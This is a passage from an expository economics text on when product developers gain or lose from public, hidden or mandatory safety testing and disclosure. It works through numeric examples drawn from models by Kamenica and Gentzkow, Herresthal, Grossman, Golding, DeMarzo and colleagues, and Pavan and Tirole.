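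A noisy test lowers the developer's expected payoff by less. With the test from the earlier examples, the developer can still buy insurance after the result, at a price that depends on the result, and its expected payoff is 9.657. If it buys the insurance before the test, its expected payoff stays at 9.675.

A secret test would instead raise the developer's payoff, because the developer could skip the insurance when it knew no loss was coming and buy it at the old price when it knew one was. With a perfect test, the payoff would rise to 9.967, at the insurer's expense.

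The Hirshleifer effect occurs only if the developer dislikes risk. Its expected wealth is 93.6 with or without the public test, so a developer that cared only about the average would be indifferent to the test. The effect also assumes that the developer can't use the result to avoid the loss. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) describes a general trade-off in which public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder to insure each other. If the developer in the example could repair the fault for 20 after the test revealed it, the test would raise its payoff to 9.894. The developer would gain from the test at any repair cost below about 54.

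### The payoff as a function of what observers believe

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides a general method for working out whether a public result helps or hurts the developer. Let μ be the probability observers assign to the product being safe, and *v*(μ) the developer's expected payoff at that belief. Before the test, μ equals the prior. The result moves μ up or down, but the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior. For the usual test and a prior of 0.90, μ rises to 0.976 with probability 0.83 and falls to 0.529 with probability 0.17, which averages to 0.90.

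The value of a public test is therefore the average of *v* at the posteriors minus *v* at the prior. Spreading out the beliefs raises the average payoff if the graph of *v* is convex (curves upwards), lowers it if the graph is concave (curves downwards), and makes no difference if the graph is a straight line.

| Payoff *v*(μ) | Shape | Untested | After a public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100μ² | Convex | 81.0 | 83.8 |
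| 100μ | Straight | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 100√μ | Concave | 94.9 | 94.4 |

The payoff might be convex if many buyers hold back until they are nearly certain the product is safe. It might be concave if most buyers need only moderate reassurance, so a failed test would drive away more buyers than a pass would attract.

When the payoff is concave everywhere, no public test can raise its average, however accurate. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy. The bureaucrat's effort is a concave function of what they expect from the policy, so no trial can raise the average effort.

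This conclusion depends on a shared prior, and Alonso and Câmara treat differing priors as a separate case. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that its product is safe, buyers are only 90% sure, and the developer's payoff is 100√μ. The developer thinks a pass is more likely than the buyers do, so it expects a payoff of 96.0 with a public test, compared with 94.9 without one. If the buyers' prior is accurate, the test will instead lower the developer's payoff by about half a point on average. Confident developers may therefore welcome public tests that lower their average payoff.

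### A regulator with a threshold

Regulators often have to make a yes-or-no decision, which puts a jump in the payoff function. Suppose the test is the usual one, and a regulator allows release only if the probability of safety is at least 0.95. Release is worth 100 points to the developer whether or not the product is safe, and a blocked product is worth nothing.

| Prior | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a fail | Payoff untested | Payoff with a public test |
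|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.931 | 0.273 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.976 | 0.529 | 0 | 83 |
| 0.97 | 0.993 | 0.802 | 100 | 87.9 |
| 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.961 | 100 | 100 |

At a prior of 0.90, the regulator would block an untested product, so a test can only help the developer, who has an 83% chance of passing. But at a prior of 0.97, the regulator would allow release without a test, so a test can only hurt the developer. The test helps if the prior is between about 0.81 and 0.95 and hurts if it is between 0.95 and about 0.993. Outside these ranges, the test result can't change the regulator's decision.

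A developer that bears some of the loss from a failure has more reason to accept the test. Suppose the developer loses 500 points from an unsafe release, as in the previous section. At a prior of 0.97, the public test now raises its payoff from 82 to 84.3, because the developer would want to cancel after a failed test anyway. At a prior of 0.99, the public test lowers its payoff by 5.9 points, the same amount as a binding release rule would.

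#### Choosing what to test

If the developer can design the test, it may prefer a less accurate one. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and the judge will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of the time, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

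With a prior of 0.90 and a perfect test, the earlier developer that gains 100 points from any release gets approval 90% of the time. If it instead chooses a test that passes every safe product and about 47% of unsafe ones, a product that passes is 95% likely to be safe, which is enough for the regulator to approve it. This happens 94.7% of the time, so replacing this test with a perfect one would lower the developer's expected payoff by 4.7 points.

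The calculation assumes that the regulator knows the design of the test and sees its true result. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this realistic for drug trials, because companies must submit the design before they collect any data. The calculation also assumes that the regulator has to accept the test the developer offers. If the regulator could withhold approval until the developer ran a better test, the developer would have less freedom to choose the test.

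### Stopping early when the regulator is watching

A developer may also test less when its testing is public. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a company that can test a product for free until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to keep the product on the market. If testing is observable, the regulator sees everything the company finds. If testing is hidden, the regulator doesn't know how long the company has tested or what it has found, unless the company discloses its findings. The model mainly applies to studies of drugs already on sale.

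Both the company and the regulator want to keep safe products and withdraw unsafe ones. Each has a *safety standard* *s*, the lowest probability of safety at which it wants to keep the product, and the company's standard is no higher than the regulator's. In the model, keeping a safe product is worth 1, withdrawing an unsafe one is worth *s*/(1 − *s*), and either mistake is worth 0.

Testing may produce conclusive proof at any moment. If the product is safe, proof of safety arrives at a rate λ₁, and if it is unsafe, proof of danger arrives at a lower rate λ₀. Because proof tends to come sooner if the product is safe, a lack of proof is weak evidence that it is unsafe. After time *t* without proof, the odds that the product is safe have fallen to e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)*t*) times their original value.

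In one example, the prior probability that a product is safe is 0.95, the regulator's standard is 0.90 and the company's is 0.50. Proof of safety arrives at a rate of 0.2 per month if the product is safe, proof of danger arrives at a rate of 0.1 per month if it is unsafe, and the deadline is 12 months. If no proof arrives, the probability of safety falls to 0.90 after about 7.5 months and to 0.85 by the deadline.

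For the first 7.5 months, a watched company has no reason to stop testing. If it finds proof, both sides agree on what to do, and if it doesn't, the regulator will still keep the product. After that, if the company kept testing without finding proof, the regulator would withdraw a product that the company still wants to keep. With these numbers, the company does better to stop than to continue in the hope of finding proof. The table gives the results for a thousand products, of which 50 are unsafe.

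| Testing | Unsafe products withdrawn | Safe products withdrawn | Company's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable, company stops at 7.5 months | 26 | 0 | 976 | 1,187 |
| Observable, company forced to continue | 50 | 86 | 914 | 1,314 |
| Hidden, company continues to the deadline | 35 | 0 | 985 | 1,264 |

Under hidden testing, the company tests until the deadline and tells the regulator only if it finds proof of danger. The regulator knows this, so when it hears nothing, it infers that the company has found no proof. The probability that the product is safe rises to 0.984, and the regulator keeps the product. The extra months of testing remove nine more unsafe products and no safe ones, so both sides are better off than when the regulator watched the testing.

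The company reveals proof of danger because it also wants unsafe products off the market, perhaps to avoid lawsuits or damage to its reputation. If it wanted to keep every product on the market regardless of safety, it would have no reason to test in either case, since the regulator already favours keeping the product there.

Hidden testing has a second equilibrium, in which the regulator withdraws any product that the company says nothing about. The company then tests and discloses as it would if the regulator could observe the testing, and the payoffs are the same. In this example, hiding the tests may not help, but it can't make either side worse off.

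#### When the regulator should watch

The regulator's gain from secrecy disappears if the company is nearly as cautious as the regulator. If the company's standard is 0.80 instead of 0.50, withdrawing an unsafe product is worth 4 to the company instead of 1, so it keeps testing until the deadline even when the regulator is watching. It starts doing this at a standard of about 0.78. At 0.80, observable testing gives the regulator its best possible payoff of 1,314, and secrecy would lower this to 1,264. The company still prefers secrecy, which raises its payoff from 1,064 to 1,090.

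The regulator also gains nothing from secrecy if it would withdraw the product without further evidence. A watched company then has a strong reason to keep testing, because only proof of safety can prevent the withdrawal. And secrecy makes no difference if the regulator's standard is above 0.984, because silence is then never enough and the company has to disclose its evidence.

A regulator facing the less cautious company can do even better by checking at random. Herresthal considers a regulator that sees the full evidence with a fixed probability, whatever the company has found. In the example, the best probability is about 12%, the highest at which the company still tests until the deadline. The regulator's payoff rises from 1,264 to 1,270, but the company's falls back to 976, so the regulator gets all the benefit of the extra testing.

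These results depend heavily on the assumption that a lack of proof is bad news. In a search for faults, finding nothing usually makes a product look safer. A watched company would then have no reason to stop early, and the regulator could not gain from hidden testing. Herresthal's argument fits better where further study may turn up weak signs of trouble, such as more patients dropping out of the treated group for unknown reasons. In an extension of the model, where evidence accumulates gradually in either direction, secrecy can also benefit both sides.

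Other models reach the opposite conclusion about who benefits. Herresthal describes one from 2009 by the economist Emeric Henry, in which research is costly and the company always wants a more favourable decision than the regulator would make. When this research is hidden, the company does more research so that it can choose which results to show. But the regulator works out the missing results, so it is better informed and the company has paid for research that did not help it. The company would be better off if it could commit in advance to publishing everything.

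## What buyers infer when a developer says nothing

In the examples so far, a test result could stop a release. Now suppose the developer will sell its product in any case, and chooses only whether to test it and whether to publish the result. Buyers can't observe the product's quality, so they pay what they expect it to be worth. If the developer publishes nothing, buyers have to decide what that implies about the product's quality.

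Grossman (1981) argues in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that rational buyers will assume the worst when a seller withholds information. For example, suppose a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples may not lie about how many a box contains, but may label it vaguely or not at all. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers will infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they will infer that a box with no label is empty.

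### Unravelling

Let a product's *quality* be the price buyers would pay if they knew everything about it, including how safe it is. Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Every developer knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this.

If nobody published anything, every product would sell for the average quality, 0.50. A developer with a better product than that would gain by publishing. Once those developers publish, the remaining products have an average quality of only 0.25, so developers with products above 0.25 publish too. The average then falls to 0.125, and after *n* rounds only developers with products below (1/2)^*n* are still silent. This process, called *unravelling*, continues until all but the very worst developers disclose.

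Disclosure is the only stable outcome. Buyers will pay only the average value of the products whose developers say nothing. The best of those products is worth more than that, so its developer would rather publish its test results. The economist Paul Milgrom made the same argument in 1981, and Joseph Stiglitz had already applied it to the labour market in 1975.

Grossman shows that unravelling does not require competition. Even a monopolist with a poor product discloses its quality, because buyers would treat silence as a sign of something worse. But this only works for facts that are easy to prove, such as a diamond's weight. The quality of a car's construction is harder to prove, so the car's maker might instead offer to pay for any breakdown. Buyers would then treat an incomplete warranty, like an incomplete label, as a sign of lower quality.

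### When silence may be innocent

A developer may say nothing because it has nothing to report. In the US Federal Trade Commission working paper *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, Golding (1982) considers a test that is inconclusive with probability *p* and that the developer can't repeat. Buyers can't tell an inconclusive result from a hidden bad one, because the developer can always claim that it never ran the test.

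Let *t* be the price of a product whose developer says nothing. A developer with a conclusive result publishes it if the quality is above *t* and hides it otherwise. The silent products therefore include a share *p* of all products, with no result and an average quality of 1/2, and a share (1 − *p*)*t*, with hidden results and an average quality of *t*/2. Buyers pay the average quality of this mixture, so

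*t* = [*p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*)*t* × *t*/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*].

Multiplying out gives (1 − *p*)*t*² + 2*pt* − *p* = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

If a quarter of tests are inconclusive, *t* = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The share of products sold in silence works out at exactly √*p*.

| Inconclusive tests | Price of a silent product | Silent products | Silent products with a hidden result |
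|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

A few inconclusive tests can let many developers hide bad results. If one test in a hundred is inconclusive, one product in ten is sold without a disclosed result, and nine out of ten of those have a bad result that the developer is hiding. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) credits the accounting scholar Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that unravelling stops in this way when the seller may have no information.

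Hiding bad results does not raise the average price. With *p* = 0.25, half of all products sell without a published result for 1/3, and the other half sell with one for an average of 2/3, so the average price is still 1/2. Buyers pay a price equal to the average quality of each group, so the average price across all products equals their average quality. This is the straight-line case from the previous section, in which no public result can change the average payoff.

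For the same reason, a developer would gain nothing on average from a reputation for publishing everything. At *p* = 0.25, it would lose an average of 0.042 per product by revealing bad results. It would gain the same average amount from inconclusive tests, because buyers would trust its silence and pay 0.50 instead of 0.33. Golding adds that the developer would be tempted to abuse this reputation, because it could sell a worthless product for 0.50 by passing it off as untested.

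### Paying to avoid suspicion

Testing leaves the average price at 1/2, so developers as a group lose whatever they spend on it. An individual developer may still have to pay for a test. Suppose a *hidden test*, one that buyers cannot observe but may expect, costs 0.10 and is inconclusive a quarter of the time.

If buyers believe that nobody tests, they pay 0.50 for a product with no published test result. A developer that tested anyway would publish the result only if it showed a quality above 0.50. A conclusive result exceeds 0.50 half the time, by 0.25 on average, so the test would be worth 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.25, or about 0.094. That is less than the test costs, so nobody tests and every developer's payoff is 0.50.

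If buyers believe that every developer tests, they pay only 1/3 for a silent product. A conclusive result exceeds 1/3 two-thirds of the time, and when it does, it exceeds it by 1/3 on average. The test is therefore now worth 0.75 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.167. This is more than its cost of 0.10, so every developer tests and has an expected payoff of 0.40. A developer that skipped the test would save the 0.10, but buyers would assume it was hiding a bad result, and its payoff would fall to 0.33.

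Both outcomes are equilibria. The second is an *expectation trap*, in which a player acquires information because others expect it to, and is worse off than in another equilibrium where it does not acquire the information.

| Cost of the test | Who tests in a stable equilibrium | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.094 | Everyone | 0.50 minus the cost |
| 0.094 to 0.167 | Everyone or nobody | 0.50 minus the cost, or 0.50 |
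| Above 0.167 | Nobody | 0.50 |

Golding finds another equilibrium in the middle range, in which only some developers test, but it is unstable. At a cost of 0.10, it requires about 16% of developers to test. If buyers expect more testing than that, they think worse of silence, and the remaining developers do better to test. If buyers expect less, the developers who test do better to stop.

A more reliable test makes the trap worse. Golding's own calculation uses a test that is never inconclusive, so when everyone tests, a product whose developer says nothing is worth nothing. Both equilibria then exist at any testing cost between 1/8 and 1/2. At a cost of 0.45, developers in the trap would keep 0.05 of an average price of 0.50.

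The loss would be smaller if testing had some benefit besides sorting the products. In Golding's model, for example, buyers who dislike risk subtract *r* times the variance of quality from what they will pay, where *r* measures how much they dislike risk. The variance for an untested product is 1/12, so a test that always reveals quality raises what buyers will pay by *r*/12 on average. At a cost of 0.10, that test would be worth running only if *r* were above 1.2. But competition might pass the benefit on to buyers, as it does in Golding's model, where new firms can enter freely.

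### A duty to publish can stop the testing

If a developer could prove that it had not tested, buyers would have no reason to suspect a hidden result and would pay 0.50. A law that requires developers to publish any result they have, but does not require them to test, has the same effect if developers obey it, because buyers can then infer that a silent developer has no conclusive result.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes a paradox in which a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When publication is voluntary, a developer can use a good result and withhold a bad one, so it will test if testing is free. Buyers know this and infer a bad result from silence, so eventually every developer tests and publishes. When publication is mandatory, the developer has to accept bad results along with good ones, and they average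 out to the 0.50 it would get without testing, so even a very small cost is enough to deter it from testing.

In the example where the test costs 0.10, a developer caught in the expectation trap would therefore gain 0.10 from a duty to publish. Adding a duty to test would remove this gain.

A seller's freedom to stay silent also depends on how the law treats direct questions. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that a buyer could ask whether the seller had investigated and received bad news. If the law required a truthful answer, voluntary disclosure would become mandatory. Silence would remain an option only if the law let sellers lie in reply to this question.

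### Results that buyers can use

Matthews and Postlewaite assume that a test only reveals how good the product already is. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes such "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise the product's value. A safety test often provides the second kind, because a buyer who knows about a weakness can work around it.

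Suppose a published result helps buyers use the product better, which adds a fixed amount to its value whatever its quality. The test still costs 0.10 and is inconclusive a quarter of the time.

| Value added by a published result | Payoff if developers must publish any result | Payoff if publication is voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, no testing | 0.40 with testing, or 0.50 without |
| 0.10 | 0.50, no testing | 0.46, with testing |
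| 0.20 | 0.55, with testing | 0.53, with testing |

When developers must publish their results, they test only if the test adds at least 0.133 in value, enough to justify its cost. When publication is voluntary, they also test when the added value is only 0.10. They would all prefer not to, but if nobody tested, each could gain by testing and publishing only good news. Even when the test is worthwhile, developers lose some of its benefit by hiding bad results that buyers could have used.

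These figures are consistent with Shavell's conclusion that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to acquire information and that mandatory disclosure is better. In the example, buyers pay the full value of what they expect to get, so the developer's payoff is also the combined payoff of developer and buyers. The example leaves out harm to third parties.

#### Developers that already suspect a fault

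Shavell's result requires that sellers and buyers start with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a homeowner who has lived in the house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could check, and whoever owns the house could then repair it.

If owners must disclose survey results, those with the most reason to suspect a problem won't commission a survey. Buyers may then mistake them for owners of better houses who saw no need for one. Some owners with little reason to worry will pay for a survey just so that buyers don't confuse them with owners who suspect a problem. A duty to publish test results could likewise lead developers not to test the products that most need it.

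If publication is voluntary, more owners investigate, but they hide bad news from buyers who could have acted on it. Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary publication can still be the better rule when owners can make repairs themselves before the sale. Developers can often make such repairs, which gives them a reason to test that doesn't depend on what buyers infer from the results.

#### Being paid for a better product

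Testing can also help a developer get paid for improving its product. Golding gives an example with two production methods. The cheaper one gives qualities between 0 and 1. The other costs an extra 1/64, or about 0.016, and gives qualities between 0.50 and 1, which raises the average from 0.50 to 0.75. Buyers can't see which method a developer used, so if nobody tests, no developer has a reason to pay for the better one.

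Now suppose a test costs 13/64 (about 0.203) and is inconclusive a quarter of the time. A developer that voluntarily improved and tested its product would gain 0.188 on average from published results but spend 0.219 on the improvement and the test. So it does neither, and its payoff stays at 0.50. If the law required every developer to test, each would improve its product, since it could publish the higher quality. The average price would rise to 0.75, leaving a developer with 0.531 after those costs.

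Requiring developers to test would therefore raise their payoff, even though none of them would test voluntarily. But if the test cost 0.25 instead of 0.203, the requirement would reduce their payoff to 0.484.

### The tests developers choose

So far, each developer has had only one test available. DeMarzo and colleagues let the developer choose privately from a set of tests, each of which may produce no result. Buyers learn which test the developer took only if it publishes the outcome. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, developers choose the test and publishing rule that minimize the price of products with no published result.

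This seems perverse, because developers sometimes have to sell at that price. It happens because buyers can't see whether a silent developer has switched tests. Suppose several free pass/fail tests are available. Each certifies only that quality is above a certain standard, and each is inconclusive a quarter of the time.

| Standard | Price after a published pass | Price of a silent product |
|---|---|---|
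| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

If buyers expected a standard of 0.50, a developer using it would receive 0.50 on average. But the developer could raise its average price to 0.508 by secretly switching to a standard of 1/3. It would pass half the time and sell for 0.67, and would still get 0.35 the rest of the time because buyers would assume it had used the harder test. A standard of 1/3 is the only one from which no secret switch would raise the average price, and once buyers expect it, the average price is again 0.50.

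DeMarzo and colleagues also show that developers prefer more reliable and more informative tests, as long as the extra information helps them stand out from silent rivals. A test that revealed exact quality would give silent products a price of 1/3, the same as a pass/fail test with a standard of 1/3. Developers gain nothing from separating good products from excellent ones, so a simple test will dominate the market if it is cheaper or more likely to give a result. If tests never failed to give a result, developers would choose the lowest standard available, and a pass would reveal very little about quality.

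Developers choose a lower standard than the one that would keep prices closest to quality. DeMarzo and colleagues measure closeness by the average squared difference between price and quality, which makes the best standard in the example about 0.58. A regulator that banned certificates below that level could also help developers. If a test costs 0.15, the expectation trap exists with a standard of 1/3 and leaves each developer with a payoff of 0.35. With a standard of 0.58, a test is worth at most 0.133 to a developer, less than its cost, so nobody tests and the payoff is 0.50.

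A developer that already has favorable private information about its product may take a harder test to distinguish itself from other developers. It will choose an easier test if its payoff is concave in what buyers believe, and a harder one if its payoff is convex.

### What a certifier can charge

When an outside company runs the test, the cost depends on what that company thinks it can charge. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) studies a certifier that designs the test and sets one fee for running it and another for letting the seller publish the score. The seller starts out knowing no more than buyers do, and buyers can't see whether the test took place.

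In their example, a product is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, so an untested product would sell for 0.50 if buyers suspected nothing. The certifier runs a perfectly accurate test for free and charges just under 0.50 to publish the score. The developer takes the test because, even if buyers would pay 0.50 for a product with no published score, proving that it is worth 1 would bring in slightly more after the fee. Buyers therefore expect the developer to test, and pay nothing for a product with no published score. The developer pays the fee half the time, so the certifier earns about 0.25 on average, half the product's average value.

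If the fee were 0.50 or more, there would also be an equilibrium in which the developer never publishes, buyers still pay 0.50, and the certifier earns nothing. Haghpanah and colleagues look for the test and fees that earn the most in the equilibrium that is worst for the certifier.

The certifier can earn more by making the test less accurate. Suppose it adds an intermediate score of 3/4, given to one in nine worthless products and one in three good ones. A product with this score is 75% likely to be good, so the developer still pays to publish the score. Developers now pay the fee on about 56% of products instead of 50%, which raises the certifier's revenue to 0.278. If the certifier gave this score more often, there would also be an equilibrium in which developers who receive it stay silent, because buyers would no longer think so poorly of products without a published score.

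The certifier's best test has a score of 0 and a continuous range of scores between 1/2 and 1. It guarantees the certifier revenue of about 0.316, leaving the developer 0.184 of the original 0.50. The developer would keep the full 0.50 if it could convince buyers that it had not taken the test. Haghpanah and colleagues conclude that a profitable certification industry is not evidence that certificates benefit the people who buy or rely on them.

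The certifier would lose this power if buyers could see whether the developer had taken the test, because a developer with no private information could then decline without making buyers suspicious. Haghpanah and colleagues describe a 1999 model by Alessandro Lizzeri in which the developer already knows its product's quality, so refusing a visible test looks like an admission of poor quality. The certifier in that model can take the whole surplus with a test that reveals almost nothing.

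DeMarzo and colleagues also examine a monopoly certifier, but they let the cost of taking the test vary among developers. The certifier charges a high fee, so fewer developers take the test, and it sets a higher standard than developers would choose for themselves. Because fewer developers take the test, buyers are less suspicious of a developer that says nothing and pay more for its product.

### Do people read silence sceptically?

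All these models assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver chose an action. They also asked both players what they believed.

Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so the market did not fully unravel into complete disclosure. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback, so senders were not making a mistake by hiding bad news.

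A small change to Golding's model shows how a developer's payoff changes when buyers infer too little from silence. Suppose buyers start with a quality estimate of 0.50 and, when a developer says nothing, lower it only half as far as they should. If every developer has a conclusive result and buyers know it, unravelling stops at a quality of 1/3 instead of continuing to 0, so developers with products below 1/3 stay silent. If a quarter of tests are inconclusive, buyers pay silent developers 0.42 for products worth 0.34 on average.

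The average price is then no longer fixed at 0.50. It rises to 0.546 when every developer tests, because buyers overpay for products whose developers say nothing.

| Cost of the test | Payoff if nobody tests | Payoff if everyone tests and buyers infer correctly | Payoff if everyone tests and buyers infer half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.506 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.446 |

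A cheap test can therefore raise a developer's expected payoff, even after its cost, if buyers are too trusting. When the test costs 0.04, developers would gain from being free to test and hide bad results, but if buyers were sceptical, developers would be better off if they had to publish their results.

When buyers infer less from silence, the expectation trap is also less likely, because a developer loses less by saying nothing. If the test costs 0.15, the trap disappears once buyers make less than about 80% of the correct adjustment. If it costs 0.10, the trap remains until they make only about 10% of the adjustment, because at that cost the test is almost worth buying even if silence doesn't make buyers suspicious at all.

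How long such mistakes last depends on what buyers can observe. Golding argues that buyers would notice if they had misjudged how often tests are inconclusive. If they believed that only 4% were inconclusive when the true figure was 25%, they would expect developers to sell 20% of products without comment, but would find that developers sold 37.5% that way, and would raise their estimate. This correction works best in a market with many similar products. Buyers of a product with few predecessors have much less to compare it with, and may not learn what a developer's silence meant until they have used the product for some time.

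## What rivals and customers infer from a release

A developer's decision whether to release a product can reveal test results that it keeps private. If outsiders know that the developer tests its products and cancels those that fail, they can infer from a release that the product passed. This may reassure customers, but it may also encourage a rival that had doubted whether anyone could make such a product safely.

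In this example, a developer has one rival that could release a similar product. The two products are equally likely to be both good or both bad. The rival sees whether the developer releases its product, but not any test results, and then decides whether to release its own.

| | Product is good | Product is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's payoff if the rival stays out | 10 | −2 |
| Developer's payoff if the rival follows | 4 | −8 |
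| Rival's payoff from following | 2 | −10 |

A company that releases nothing gets 0. The rival follows if it is at least 5/6 sure that the product is good, because a 5/6 chance of gaining 2 just makes up for a 1/6 chance of losing 10.

If the rival knows that the developer hasn't tested, it learns nothing from a release and stays out. The developer's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. If the developer instead runs a free and perfectly accurate test, and the rival knows this, the developer releases only good products and the rival follows every release. The developer's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 4 = 2. Avoiding bad releases raises the expected payoff by 1, but the extra competition lowers it by 3.

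The developer would still get 4 if it could convince the rival that it would ignore the test result and release everything. But the rival has no reason to believe this, because once the developer knew that a product was bad, it would rather cancel it than lose 2.

Whether the free test hurts depends on the prior.

| Prior that the product is good | Payoff if known to be untested | Payoff with a known perfect test |
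|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.90 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The test lowers the payoff when the prior is between 1/4 and 5/6. Below that range, the developer has little to lose because an untested release would earn almost nothing. Above it, the rival follows even an untested release, so the developer may as well find out whether its product is good. The loss is greatest just below 5/6, where the rival is close to following.

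### When the rival can only guess

Now suppose that the test is hidden, so the rival has to rely on what it expects.

If the rival expects no test, it stays out after a release. Releasing untested is then worth 4 to the developer, and testing in secret is worth 5 minus the cost of the test. The developer therefore tests only if the cost is below 1.

If the rival expects the developer to test, the rival follows every release. Testing then gives the developer an expected payoff of 2 minus the cost of the test. Without the test, the developer would lose 2 on average by releasing, so it would release nothing and get 0. The developer therefore tests if the cost is below 2.

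| Cost of the test | What the developer does in equilibrium | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Tests | 2 minus the cost |
| 1 to 2 | Tests, or releases untested | 2 minus the cost, or 4 |
| Above 2 | Does not test | 4 if it releases |

When the test costs 1.5, the developer gets 0.5 in the equilibrium with testing and 4 in the one without. This is an expectation trap like the one buyers' suspicions created in Golding's model. The test itself accounts for 1.5 of the 3.5-point difference, and the rival's response accounts for the other 2. A third equilibrium, in which the developer tests 80% of the time, is unstable, like the middle equilibrium in Golding's model.

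When the test costs less than 1, the developer has no better equilibrium, because it will test and the rival knows it. Lowering the cost of testing can therefore make the developer worse off. If the cost drops from 2.5 to 0.5, the payoff of a developer that used to release untested falls from 4 to 1.5. Neyman's argument still holds, since testing is the developer's best choice given what the rival expects.

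The developer does 3.5 points worse in the equilibrium with testing, but other people may be better off. At a cost of 1.5, the rival earns 1 point on average if the developer tests and nothing if it doesn't. Testing also keeps bad products off the market, whereas half of all untested releases are bad. If each bad release did more than 5 points of harm to people outside the two companies, the equilibrium with testing would be better overall.

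### Why the expectation fulfils itself

Pavan and Tirole (2025), in *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It*, analyse a broad class of games in which a *leader* privately chooses how much to learn about an unknown fact, then decides whether to engage with a *follower*. The follower sees only whether the leader engages, and reacts in a more or less friendly way.

In all these games, news that makes the leader keen to engage would make the follower respond less favorably to the leader. The standard example is the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. Owners are keenest to sell the worst cars, or "lemons", so buyers offer less for any car on sale. In the release game, the developer is keenest to launch a good product, which is also the product the rival most wants to copy.

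A trap requires what Pavan and Tirole call *expectation conformity*, which means that extra information is worth more to the leader when the follower expects the leader to have it. Let V(*x*, *y*) be the leader's payoff, before the cost of information, if it acquires information *x* when the follower expects *y*. Expectation conformity between testing and not testing requires that

V(test, test) − V(no test, test) > V(test, no test) − V(no test, no test).

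In the release game, the left side is 2 − 0 = 2 and the right side is 5 − 4 = 1. Any test cost between 1 and 2 allows both equilibria.

Two effects produce this result. First, the follower reacts less favourably to a leader it believes to be well informed, because such a leader engages more selectively. Second, information becomes more valuable to the leader when the follower is unfriendly. In the example, a rival that follows takes 6 points from the developer on every release. Testing limits this loss to good products, because the developer no longer releases bad ones.

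Pavan and Tirole prove that both effects are present if more information makes the leader engage less often. The test meets this condition because it halves the number of releases, but the condition fails for a developer that would not release an untested product. With a prior of 0.10, for example, only a product that has passed the test is worth releasing, so the rival draws the same conclusion from a release no matter how much testing it expects. Developers with promising products are therefore more at risk of traps than those with doubtful ones.

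When there are two equilibria, the leader prefers the one in which it acquires less information because the follower is friendlier there. Even if the leader acquired the larger amount of information in that equilibrium, it would do better than in the other one, and it acquires less because that is better still. In the example, a developer whose rival believes it hasn't tested could pay 1.5 for a secret test and get 3.5, compared with 0.5 in the equilibrium with testing. It skips the test because it then gets 4.

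#### A market with two prices

One of Pavan and Tirole's examples shows the same process when the leader, here the owner of an asset, can choose how much to learn. The asset is worth between 0 and 1 to the owner, who doesn't know the exact value, and all values in that range are equally likely. Competing buyers value it at 0.25 more than the owner does. The owner can spend ρ²/20 to learn the true value with probability ρ.

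If buyers knew that the owner had learned nothing, they would pay 0.75, the average value to them, and the owner would always sell. But at that price the owner gains from a little secret research, because it can then keep the asset if it finds that it is worth more than 0.75. Buyers anticipate this and pay less. At the lower price, the owner loses more if it sells a valuable asset by mistake, so it does more research, and buyers lower the price again.

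| Probability that the owner learns the value | Price | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0, if buyers could be sure of it | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The last two rows are both equilibria. Competition leaves buyers with nothing in either case, so the owner bears the whole loss from research and from sales that no longer happen.

#### Entering a new market

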